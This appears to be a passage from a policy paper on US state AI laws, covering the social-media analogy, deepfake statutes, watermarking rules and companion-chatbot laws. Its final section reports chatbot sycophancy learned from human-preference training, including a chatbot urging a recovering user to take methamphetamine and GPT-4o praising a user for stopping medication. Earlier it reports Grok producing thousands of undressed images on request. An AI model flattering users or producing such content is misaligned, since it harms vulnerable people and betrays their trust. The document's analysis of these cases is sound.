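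Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed legislators, and the answers suggest why social media would be an attractive subject for legislation. About half of each party (53% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans) thought the risks of personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, outweighed the benefits. The parties differed much more on police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought so. Both parties also liked mild tools such as privacy rules and risk assessments, but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to something softer, compared with 67% of Democrats. A sponsor who wants votes from both parties would do well to choose a subject like recommendations and a remedy like disclosure.

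The survey is weak evidence, however. The researchers invited 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices responded, a rate of about 2%. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and the survey predates ChatGPT. The four case studies cover only bills that passed, and none concerns deepfakes, companion chatbots or frontier models. They show that sponsors choose among policy areas when framing a bill, and make it plausible that later AI laws got their framing this way, but confirming that would take separate evidence for each family of laws.

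In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener was asked which of his colleagues in California understood technology. He named Buffy Wicks, who had carried a 2024 bill on disclosing synthetic content, and described her background as child protection work "around social media and so forth". Legislators with careers like hers could apply ideas about social media to AI, but her career alone doesn't show which ideas she applied.

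### Two uses of the social media comparison

Legislators compare AI with social media to make two different arguments. The first is that AI harms people in the ways social media does, so similar rules should work. The second is that lawmakers waited too long to regulate social media and shouldn't do the same with AI. The second argument doesn't depend on the type of harm, so it can support a bill on bioweapons as well as one on deepfakes.

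Wiener has argued for acting early on AI since the beginning. When he published an outline of his first frontier bill in 2023, he said in a press release that society "made a mistake" with social media and that California should "not play catch up when it may be too late" on AI. His office's February 2024 announcement of the full bill, SB 1047, referred to "hard lessons learned over the last decade". In the 2025 podcast he said most people can see both the benefits and the damage of social media, and think that "maybe we should have done something about that".

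A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024), also supported SB 1047, partly because lawmakers were still trying to catch up on data privacy and social media. In a 2025 speech that Capitol Weekly published as *Senator Scott Wiener California and AI*, Wiener argued that states had to act because Congress had not. He said its inaction on AI was no surprise, since it had passed no law on social media or data privacy either.

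Yet SB 1047 did not treat AI as a kind of social media. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) describes its targets as new pathogens and cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banks. He was not copying social media law, however often his speeches mention social media. A weakness of the timing argument is that it assumes there was a good law to pass in time, when a legislature that acts early has to write that law with very little evidence of what works.

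Appel (2024) makes a scholarly case for the resemblance argument in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*. She compares chatbots such as ChatGPT with platforms such as Facebook on 21 features and finds that they match on 12. Both record what users do and adapt to them, and both use algorithms that outsiders can't inspect. The most important similarity for her argument is that companies in both industries have to decide what content to allow, and they face accusations of bias whatever they decide. Appel argues that the remaining differences are mostly ones of degree, so regulators can reuse what they learned about audits, researchers' access to data, elections and the wellbeing of young users.

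Appel limits the argument to content moderation, and the differences she lists show why. Social media connects people with each other, whereas chatbot users talk to the AI itself. Platforms usually remove a post after someone has seen it, while AI companies use training to try to shape an answer before it is generated. A legal duty to take content down would therefore miss the stage at which developers make their main decisions. Generative AI also has many uses besides communication, including writing software, and Appel notes the view that its destructive potential may be much greater. Counting the similarities between social media and generative AI gives each feature the same weight, but for frontier risk, AI's general-purpose nature matters more than most of the other features.

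The comparison with social media can even support rules for AI developers. One expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel saw "a direct analogy to social media" in the question of who should be responsible. The expert argued that although individuals share misinformation, platforms are the best place to intervene, and that the equivalent for AI is the upstream company. This analogy is about responsibility and does not settle what counts as harm.

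### Do content harms crowd out frontier risk?

If legislators spend their time on deepfakes and chatbots, they may have no time left to address bioweapons. An older, opposite complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does today. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, made that complaint about SB 1047, saying it addressed hypothetical risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

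Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the older complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

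The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

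So hearing about existential risks from AI doesn't seem to make people stop caring about its present harms. That is mildly encouraging, but Hoes and Gilardi focus on this effect and don't settle whether attention to present harms crowds out concern about existential risks. They also measured opinions just after people read headlines. A voter can worry about both dangers at once, whereas a committee that spends an afternoon on deepfakes can't spend the same afternoon on frontier models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

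*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the older complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, into its premises. It examines whether each supposed effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. The reverse claim, that present harms crowd out frontier risk in legislatures, needs the same treatment. States pass many deepfake laws and few frontier laws, but proving the claim would also require evidence that legislators would have taken up frontier risk if the deepfake bills hadn't been there.

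California's 2024 session suggests that legislators can work on frontier AI and other AI issues at the same time. The session began with more than 50 AI bills. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, labelling and automated decisions, and said he supported his colleagues' work on them. He explained that the legislature usually considers bills one by one, so a frontier bill doesn't have to displace a deepfake bill. He also noted that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 opposed the other bills too, which suggests that opposition was a bigger obstacle than lack of attention.

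But Wiener was defending his own bill, and California's legislature is about as well staffed as any in the country. Crowding out is more likely where legislators meet for a couple of months a year and have hardly any staff, and none of this research tests for it there. The committee reports are also inconclusive. Committees mention content harms about as much as researchers do, though one might expect them to do so much more if those harms had taken over the agenda.

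Advocates may also be shifting attention from catastrophic risks to more familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They found that concern about AI rises when the harm is close to home, such as losing a job, a relationship or one's mental health. They recommend emphasising such harms because warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. An organisation that follows this advice could end up asking legislators for chatbot rules even if its real worry is bioweapons.

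## Deepfake laws

Texas, California and Virginia passed the first state laws on deepfakes in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) examined 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that most dealt with politics or sexually explicit content. Legislators usually handle these two subjects separately because each has its own older law to build on, so a state's election and sexual deepfake laws may have little in common except the technology.

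### Counting bills and laws

CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a report based on a legislation tracker at the University of Denver, counts more than 400 state bills on deepfakes and other synthetic media from 2019 to April 2026. About 130 are about elections, and about 40 are about nonconsensual sexual images of real people. States introduced 125 of the bills in 2025, compared with one in 2022. These numbers are rough because CAID identified the election and sexual-image bills by words in their titles, which missed any with a vague title, and because the yearly figures cover only states whose sessions follow the calendar year.

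According to CAID, narrow bills tend to pass when older law offers a model. A sponsor can name a victim, ban an act, set a penalty and cite the existing criminal code, whereas a bill that needs a new kind of regulator tends to stall. Walker similarly describes legislators as reasoning by analogy, but with neighbouring states rather than older statutes.

The explanation is plausible, but CAID's figures are poor evidence for it because its table of outcomes has only about 23 enacted laws. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 enacted in 2025 by 10 July. Of those, 42 concerned sexually explicit deepfakes and eight concerned political communications, so most of the laws that pass do seem to address a narrow and familiar kind of harm.

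CAID also gets some facts wrong. It reports that Michigan, Indiana and Maine had introduced no deepfake bills. The *Tracker* from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for election deepfake laws, lists laws enacted in Michigan in November 2023, Indiana in March 2024 and Maine in March 2026. CAID's keyword filter probably missed them. CAID describes the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill on sexual deepfakes, as law since 2024, but the Senate did not pass it until January 2026. It had stalled in the House by that November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). CAID's report is therefore useful for the rough number of bills, but not for which became law.

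### Election deepfakes

Public Citizen's list shows that states passed few election deepfake laws at first and then many in a short time. Two states passed one in 2019, three more in 2023, sixteen in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in the first half of 2026. That makes 33 states, although Massachusetts's law has expired and a court struck down Hawaii's. *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, by the government relations firm MultiState, gave the total as 31 in July 2026. Virginia, one of the first states to pass a law on sexual deepfakes, has no election deepfake law because its governor vetoed one in 2025.

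The sequence looks like the lower and middle parts of one of Gray's S-curves, and her warning about those curves applies because many states had the same reasons to act at the same time. Cheap tools for making convincing fakes appeared in 2022 and 2023, and 2024 was a presidential election year. Louisiana is a more suggestive case. Its governor vetoed two such bills in June 2024, and the state enacted one in June 2026, when about 30 others already had a law. Holding out may have become awkward, as Walker would predict, or the third bill may just have been better.

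The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) adds two subsections to a section of the state's Election Code. It defines a "deep fake video" as one "created with the intent to deceive" in which a real person appears to be "performing an action that did not occur in reality". Making one is a crime if the maker also gets it published within 30 days of an election and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The Senate first passed the bill by 31 votes to 0, and the House by 141 to 3.

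Under this wording, someone who shares a stranger's fake commits no offence, because the same person has to make the video and cause its publication. The law does not cover a fake recording of a phone call, because that is not a video. An earlier version from the Texas Legislature (2019) covered only videos "created with artificial intelligence". The definition now does not mention AI, so the law also covers a fake that someone makes by hand with ordinary editing software.

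Legislators in California knew about the Texas law. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019), an analysis written for a vote on California's own bill, describes it, including the penalty of up to a year in jail. But California built on its own 1998 law on doctored photographs in campaign material, which nobody had updated for two decades. That law followed a 1997 incident in which a candidate for the Illinois legislature pasted his face over someone else's in a photograph, so that he appeared to have taken part in a bill signing.

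AB 730 repealed that law but kept much of its structure. Both laws apply to people who act with "actual malice", a standard from libel law that means knowing the material is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Both allow the material if it carries a disclaimer, and both let the candidate sue. AB 730 added audio and video, limited the ban to the 60 days before an election, and removed registered voters' right to ask a court to stop publication.

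The first two election laws differ in wording, penalty and time limit, and neither resembles a social media law. AB 730 included a clause preserving Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that protects online services from liability for most of what their users post. Later election laws also typically exempt platforms, according to MultiState.

Most states allow deepfakes if they are labelled, and the most common time limit covers the 90 days before an election. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as banning deceptive deepfakes even with a label, but CAID lists Oregon among the clearest examples of a disclosure law, so one of the two is wrong about Oregon. Colorado requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when.

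Opponents of AB 730 pointed out that a court may not decide a case before election day, and that damages paid afterward do not make the election fairer. Most laws of this kind share this weakness. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union of California also worried that voters might trust any video without a label, and that a candidate could sue to cast doubt on a genuine recording. Courts have since blocked some election deepfake laws, mostly on free speech grounds.

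### Sexual images

In 2014, Virginia passed a law against spreading nude images of people to harass them, often called a "revenge porn" law. In 2019 it extended that law to deepfakes, as Williams Mullen's *Virginia Takes First Step to Address “Deep Fake” Images and Video* (2019) explained. Under the Code of Virginia's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty*, the victim, "another person", now includes someone whose image was used to make or alter the picture. The victim must be "recognizable as an actual person" by "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", so a real face on an invented body is enough.

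The offence is maliciously sharing or selling such an image "with the intent to coerce, harass, or intimidate". The image can be "created by any means whatsoever", so this law also applies whether or not AI was used to make it.

| Feature | Texas's election law | Virginia's intimate-image law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | A person who makes a fake video and gets it published | A person who shares or sells the image |
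| What event triggers it | Publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Sharing or sale without permission, with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate |
| Whether it acts before or after harm | After | After |
| What information it produces | None | None |
| What it can order | Up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000 | Punishment for a misdemeanour of the most serious class |

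This design makes sense when the culprit has a grudge and the picture itself is the evidence. But because the Virginia law grew out of harassment law, it leaves gaps. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague and keeps them on his phone commits no offence under this section. If he sells them, he can argue that he wanted the money and did not intend to intimidate anyone. Texas closed the first gap with a separate 2025 law that makes it a crime to create such an image without consent.

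More states have laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes. The number with a sexual deepfake law rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, and Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counted 46 by January 2026. Some of those laws cover only child sexual abuse material and others only adults, while 18 states had addressed both. CAID notes that states have mostly extended their harassment, stalking or revenge porn statutes, as Virginia did. The claim that states copied a social media template is therefore wrong for the largest group of deepfake laws.

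### Getting images taken down

Virginia's law protects internet providers from responsibility for images that other people post. Deepfake laws took on elements of social media regulation later, when they began to impose duties on platforms.

The most important deepfake law is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed into law in May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or synthetic, without their consent. Its rules for platforms took effect a year later, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Platforms must give people a way to report an image, and must remove it and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that this duty covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which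 enforces consumer protection law, can seek $53,088 per violation. It also runs a website where people can report platforms that fail to act, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

Some states have similar rules. California's SB 981 of 2024 requires social media platforms to let users report sexual deepfakes of themselves, and New York lets victims ask a court to order a website to remove an image. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and take reports from users, but a federal judge ruled that Section 230 overrides it. CAID expects more bills of this kind, with New York, California and New Jersey considering liability for platforms that miss a removal deadline.

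These laws are social media rules, since they regulate platforms through reports, deadlines and removal. But notices and removal are older than social media. Federal copyright law has used them since 1998, so a removal duty need not come from a social media law.

The intimate-image laws achieve much of their purpose. A victim can demand that an online fake of herself be removed within two days without knowing who made it, hiring a lawyer or living in a particular state. Prosecutors get an offence similar to ones they already know. The older definitions refer to a likeness instead of a technology, so they do not go out of date when someone releases a better image model. Election deepfakes are harder to address by law because they can do their damage in a weekend.

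The removal duty extends only to "identical copies" of a reported image, so someone who can generate a new fake in a minute can post a slightly different one after each removal, and the victim has to start again. In May 2026 the FTC sent its first warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). But the platform rules cover what a site hosts and how it handles requests, and do not forbid it from offering the tool.

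Laws that punish individuals can do little when a tool makes deepfakes easy to create. In late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs, and it produced thousands of such images, at one point more than 6,700 an hour. Publishing a fake nude had by then been a federal crime for seven months, and nearly every state had some law on sexual deepfakes. But many of the requests were to put someone in a bikini, and a law like Virginia's, which requires nudity or obscenity, might not cover those images.

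### Rules for the makers of tools

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, from training data to payment systems, and checks which of them the law covers. It reviews 63 laws from 44 states, taken from a list last consulted on 7 May 2026. The great majority punish individuals who make, request or spread the images. Only five laws, or 7.9%, explicitly address technology companies or their products. California's SB 981 and the New York law concern places where the images appear. The other three, from Arkansas, Tennessee and Texas, concern the tools used to make the images, and the Texas law mentions developers in an exemption.

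Arkansas's HB 1529 lets the attorney general sue a "provider or developer of image generation technology" if someone used the technology to make a deepfake and the company lacked reasonable safeguards. California's SB 981 requires social media platforms to deal with images already online that a user has reported. HB 1529 therefore gives a company a reason to test its model and block certain requests before release, which is much closer to what a frontier developer law would require.

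Tennessee's law covers tools "designed for the purpose" of making the images, while Arkansas's covers tools that somebody has used to make them. Ding and colleagues give the example of a nudify app that nobody has used yet, which Tennessee's law could cover and Arkansas's might not. Tennessee's law probably does not cover a general-purpose image model, because its developer did not design it to undress people. Arkansas's law could cover that model once a user makes such an image with it, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

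Minnesota went further in May 2026. Its law forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software to let users nudify a picture of an identifiable person. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). The law took effect on 1 August, but an appeals court put it on hold in October while xAI challenges it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Ding and colleagues read the law as regulating the services people use, not the models underneath. That distinction hardly matters for Grok, because one company is the developer, the deployer and the platform, but it matters a lot when a hobbyist downloads an open model and runs it at home.

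The Grok episode also showed why rules for a single service can fail. In January 2026 X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the model through Grok's website and app. Minnesota's wording would cover all three, because it applies to whoever controls any such service. Open models are harder to regulate. Researchers found almost 35,000 altered versions of image models on the sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, most of them sexual and apparently meant for making fakes of real people. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

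Companies that provide hosting and other services to deepfake sites may have more power over them than most of the statutes do. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025. It closed because a company it relied on had permanently cut off its service. None of the five state laws covers such companies.

Arkansas's law could be a rough model for one kind of frontier risk. If a legislature replaced "deepfake" with "instructions for making a pathogen", the law would penalise developers for weak safeguards against dangerous misuse. But the state could sue only after somebody had misused the model, which may be too late to prevent harm from a pathogen. The law would also not cover a model that acted without a user's request, because it applies only when a person has used the tool to produce something forbidden.

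### Labels and watermarks

Provenance rules, which concern records of where a picture, video or recording came from, regulate developers more directly. California's SB 942, the *California AI Transparency Act* (California Business and Professions Code, 2024), became the main state law on the subject. It applies to a "covered provider", defined as someone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system. The system must be publicly accessible in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users (Mayer Brown, 2025).

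According to the National Law Review, since 2 August 2026 these developers have had to let users add a visible label to the content they make, embed a hidden mark in it that software can read, and offer a free tool for checking whether content came from their system. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the law as covering services that create or alter images, video and audio.

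A hidden mark is of little use if nobody checks for it, so the California Legislature passed *California Assembly Bill 853* in 2025 to involve other companies. Starting in 2027, it requires large platforms to check users' posts for provenance data. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must offer an option to mark what their new devices capture. If this works, the developer marks a synthetic video, the platform detects the mark, and a genuine video can also carry a mark. The bill also imposes duties on websites that offer generative models for download, which is a reasonable response to the traffic between Civitai and Hugging Face.

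AB 853 also delayed the developers' duties by seven months, to match the start of similar rules in the European Union. The leaders of the group that wrote Europe's rules on marking AI content say in the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026; the headline is a day early) that California's law was instrumental in defining those rules. Legislators elsewhere could therefore copy either set of rules and end up with much the same system.

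SB 942 is the deepfake law closest to a frontier law in whom it regulates and when it applies. It requires the firm that produces the system to build in watermarking before anyone misuses the system, is harmed or complains. It also shows that a legislature can give AI developers an engineering task. But that task concerns the system's output. A watermark can show that a picture came from a particular company's model, but not whether that model can write a working cyberattack or help someone culture a virus.

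The act's definition of AI is broad enough to cover an autonomous agent, since it includes systems whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Its duties are much narrower: they concern labelling and checking media such as pictures, so they don't address an agent that breaks into a server. The threshold of a million users suits fake videos, which do more harm the more people can make them. But a laboratory testing its most powerful model before release might fall far below that threshold, with only a few hundred users, all employees.

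## Companion chatbot laws

Companion chatbot laws are much closer to social media regulation than most deepfake laws, which grew out of election and criminal law. Two of the newest companion chatbot laws take their age checks directly from a social media statute. Companion chatbot laws have also spread quickly. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September.

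### From addictive feeds to chatbots

Buffy Wicks, a California legislator with a background in child protection, carried the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The act requires online services that children are likely to use to consider children's best interests and to make protective privacy and safety settings the default. Design codes like this regulate how a service works rather than which posts it carries.

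Two years later California restricted "addictive feeds", which pick posts for each user based on that user's data. Companies need a parent's consent to show minors such feeds or to send them notifications at night or during school hours. In a press release, the Governor of California (2024) presented this law as building on the design code. New York's SAFE for Kids Act also requires parental consent for these feeds, as GigaLaw's *N.Y. Governor Signs Bill Limiting 'Addictive' Social Media Feeds for Kids* reported. Both California laws soon faced First Amendment challenges.

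New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots. It did so in its 2025 budget, and the rules took effect that November, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) forbids companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Pluribus News reported that legislators took this text from broader bills and left out a requirement for parental permission.

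California's SB 243 followed in October 2025, and its early history shows that some legislators saw chatbots as a continuation of social media. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis prepared for a committee vote in April 2025, listed only the addictive-feeds law and the design code as existing law on the subject, apart from free speech rights. The draft at that stage required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging people to use them more. Paediatricians who supported the bill pointed out that other digital products had long used such rewards to keep people engaged.

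Legislators dropped that clause and a requirement for outside audits before SB 243 passed. By July, another committee had also traced the bill to a different law. *Companion chatbots* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cited a 2018 ban on using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. SB 243 as enacted mostly requires disclosures and crisis protocols, so it draws less on social media law than its first draft did.

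The second round of laws moved back towards social media regulation. On 10 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which adds much more detailed rules for children. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the same package of 13 bills included a law against "addictive" social media features for users under 16. New York passed a second chatbot law on 28 October. Governor Kathy Hochul said it built on the SAFE for Kids Act, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

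Some of the same people worked on both social media and chatbot laws. Wicks was a coauthor of Adam's Law, as was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written a 2025 law on warning labels for social media. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, sponsored an earlier California chatbot bill. It also worked with State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on New York's second law, according to the New York State Senate, so it probably helped ideas pass between the two states.

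### Matching clauses

| Type of rule | Social media law or design code | Chatbot law |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | California's 2024 law: the company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor" | Adam's Law: the same test, if a phone or app store can't supply the user's age |
| Features that prolong use | The 2024 law: no notifications to minors at night or during school hours without a parent's consent | Adam's Law: notifications off, one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings |
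| Warnings | California's 2025 law: warning labels on social media for users under 18 | SB 243: a notice that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" |
| Parental tools | The 2024 law: controls over a child's access and the platform's features | Adam's Law: controls over each default setting, and a way to block access for a child under 16 |
| Protective defaults | The 2022 design code: protective privacy and safety settings | Adam's Law: no memory of past conversations |

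The age checks are the clearest example of borrowing from social media law. Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), cites the section of California's Health and Safety Code that restricts addictive feeds. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the attorney general's forthcoming rules for social media will therefore also set the standard for chatbots used in a web browser. The proposed rules allow facial analysis or government identification but do not accept a user's own word. New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), also relies on the age-check methods that the SAFE for Kids Act permits.

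The warnings are weaker evidence of copying. Newsom signed SB 243 and the social media label law on the same day, and SB 243 had contained its warning since at least March. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* (2025) compared the social media label to a tobacco warning, so both warnings may follow a much older approach to regulating products that harm young people.

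All twelve states require that users be told they are talking to a machine, and require a crisis protocol for when users mention suicide. Neither duty has a close equivalent in these social media laws. A feed shows a lonely teenager other people's posts, whereas a companion chatbot answers him and may tell him that it loves him. The 2018 bot law already required some disclosure, but it was meant to prevent deception. A user can know that he is talking to software and still become dependent on it, so a reminder every three hours may not achieve much.

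### SB 243 under the five features

| Feature | SB 243 |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California |
| What event triggers it | Offering the chatbot, with extra duties if the operator knows that a user is a minor |
| Whether it acts before or after harm | Before (notices and a crisis protocol), with lawsuits afterwards |
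| What information it produces | Notices to users, a published protocol and, from July 2027, a yearly count of crisis referrals |
| What it can order | An injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation and legal fees, if an injured person sues |

The operator is whoever deploys the chatbot, who may not have developed the underlying model. If a start-up builds an AI girlfriend on another company's model, the start-up has to comply with SB 243, but the model's developer does not unless it also offers a companion chatbot of its own.

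The yearly report contains little information about how the chatbot behaves. The first draft would have required companies to count how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user, which would have been a rough measure of the model's own misbehaviour. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), instead requires companies to report how often they referred users to a crisis service and to describe their protocols. A high number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress, that the detection software is good, or that it is oversensitive.

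Adam's Law keeps the crisis protocol but replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors. Those duties seem to lapse in January 2027, six months before most of the new ones begin. From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed version, and document what it did to reduce those risks. It must also submit to independent audits and let outsiders report incidents. A law on frontier developers would need similar preventive duties, but these cover only harms to children who use the chatbot.

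New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Under the second law, she can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Such an order could affect the model itself, but only because the company obtained data unlawfully.

### How the twelve states differ

The states changed the template substantially, starting with the definition of a companion chatbot. New York's 2025 law covers a system only if it remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. California's law covers a chatbot that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship. If a man treats a general-purpose assistant as his wife, and it remembers their conversations but never asks how he feels, California's law probably covers it but New York's 2025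 law probably doesn't. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further than either and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

The states also differ on minors. Tobey and colleagues explain that in most of the twelve, companies must give a user extra protection once they know, or have reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages. Connecticut forbids them to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions.

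Connecticut's test resembles one in California's AB 1064, a bill by Bauer-Kahan that Newsom vetoed in 2025. The bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that Newsom feared it could lead to a total ban. Connecticut may have borrowed the test from this bill, though the resemblance doesn't prove it. The test is one of the duties in these laws closest to a rule on dangerous capabilities, because it depends on what a system could do and applies before the system has harmed anyone.

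Crisis protocols vary less. Oregon's law requires companies to use "clinical best practices" to decide what else the AI should do if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, a phrase that also appears in SB 243 and seems to have been copied.

### Victims and critics

Supporters of these laws can point to specific cases involving children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of increasingly intimate conversations with a chatbot, according to a wrongful death lawsuit. Another family sued, alleging that chatbots suggested self-harm to their 17-year-old son and told him that murder could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

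Cases like these make a law easier to write and to pass. The company is known, it may have a record of the conversation, and crisis lines already exist. California's Senate approved an earlier version of Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0, and OpenAI supported the law. Proposals for federal preemption also tend to exempt child safety laws. Sponsors of frontier bills have no comparable victims to name, because those bills aim to prevent harm before it occurs.

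There is also some evidence that companion chatbots help people. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using one said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. It also notes that companies may have to analyse and keep sensitive conversations to detect a crisis, which would reduce users' privacy.

Critics say New York's second law is too broad. It bars chatbots from giving minors "personal opinions" or implying a professional relationship with them, which could affect an ordinary homework-tutoring chatbot. The Business Council of New York State said the bill would in effect ban minors from useful tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and forbidden behaviour is unclear.

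*AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues more broadly that legislators are writing rules for today's text-based chatbots and that future products will not fit them. For example, mandatory notices could interrupt AI that gives real-time help to people with hearing or cognitive problems.

This criticism seems overstated for California. The state's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, and a hearing aid that captions speech does not meet them. SB 243's general notice requirement applies only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. New York's second law expressly covers both spoken and written conversation. The criticism is more convincing for the five states whose laws cover almost any simulated conversation, although legislatures can amend their laws, as California did within a year.

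However, all of these laws depend on conversation. An assistant that made purchases and sent messages for a teenager but hardly talked with them might fall outside most of their definitions.

### Flattery and misalignment

A chatbot that flatters its users may be misaligned. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy", and it can arise from ordinary training. Developers typically refine a model by having people judge its answers, then training it to give more of the kinds they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even if the developer wanted it to be honest.

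The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of Adam's Law, gives much the same explanation. It cites a Stanford study in which AI endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. Sycophancy also made users trust the AI more and want to use it again, so companies have a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

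The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described two examples in its 2025 analysis. In a test, a chatbot told a man who was trying to quit methamphetamine that he needed a small dose to get through the working week. In the other example, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o four days after releasing it because the chatbot had become too flattering. It had told one user who reported stopping their medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI presumably did not intend this, since it reversed the update so quickly.

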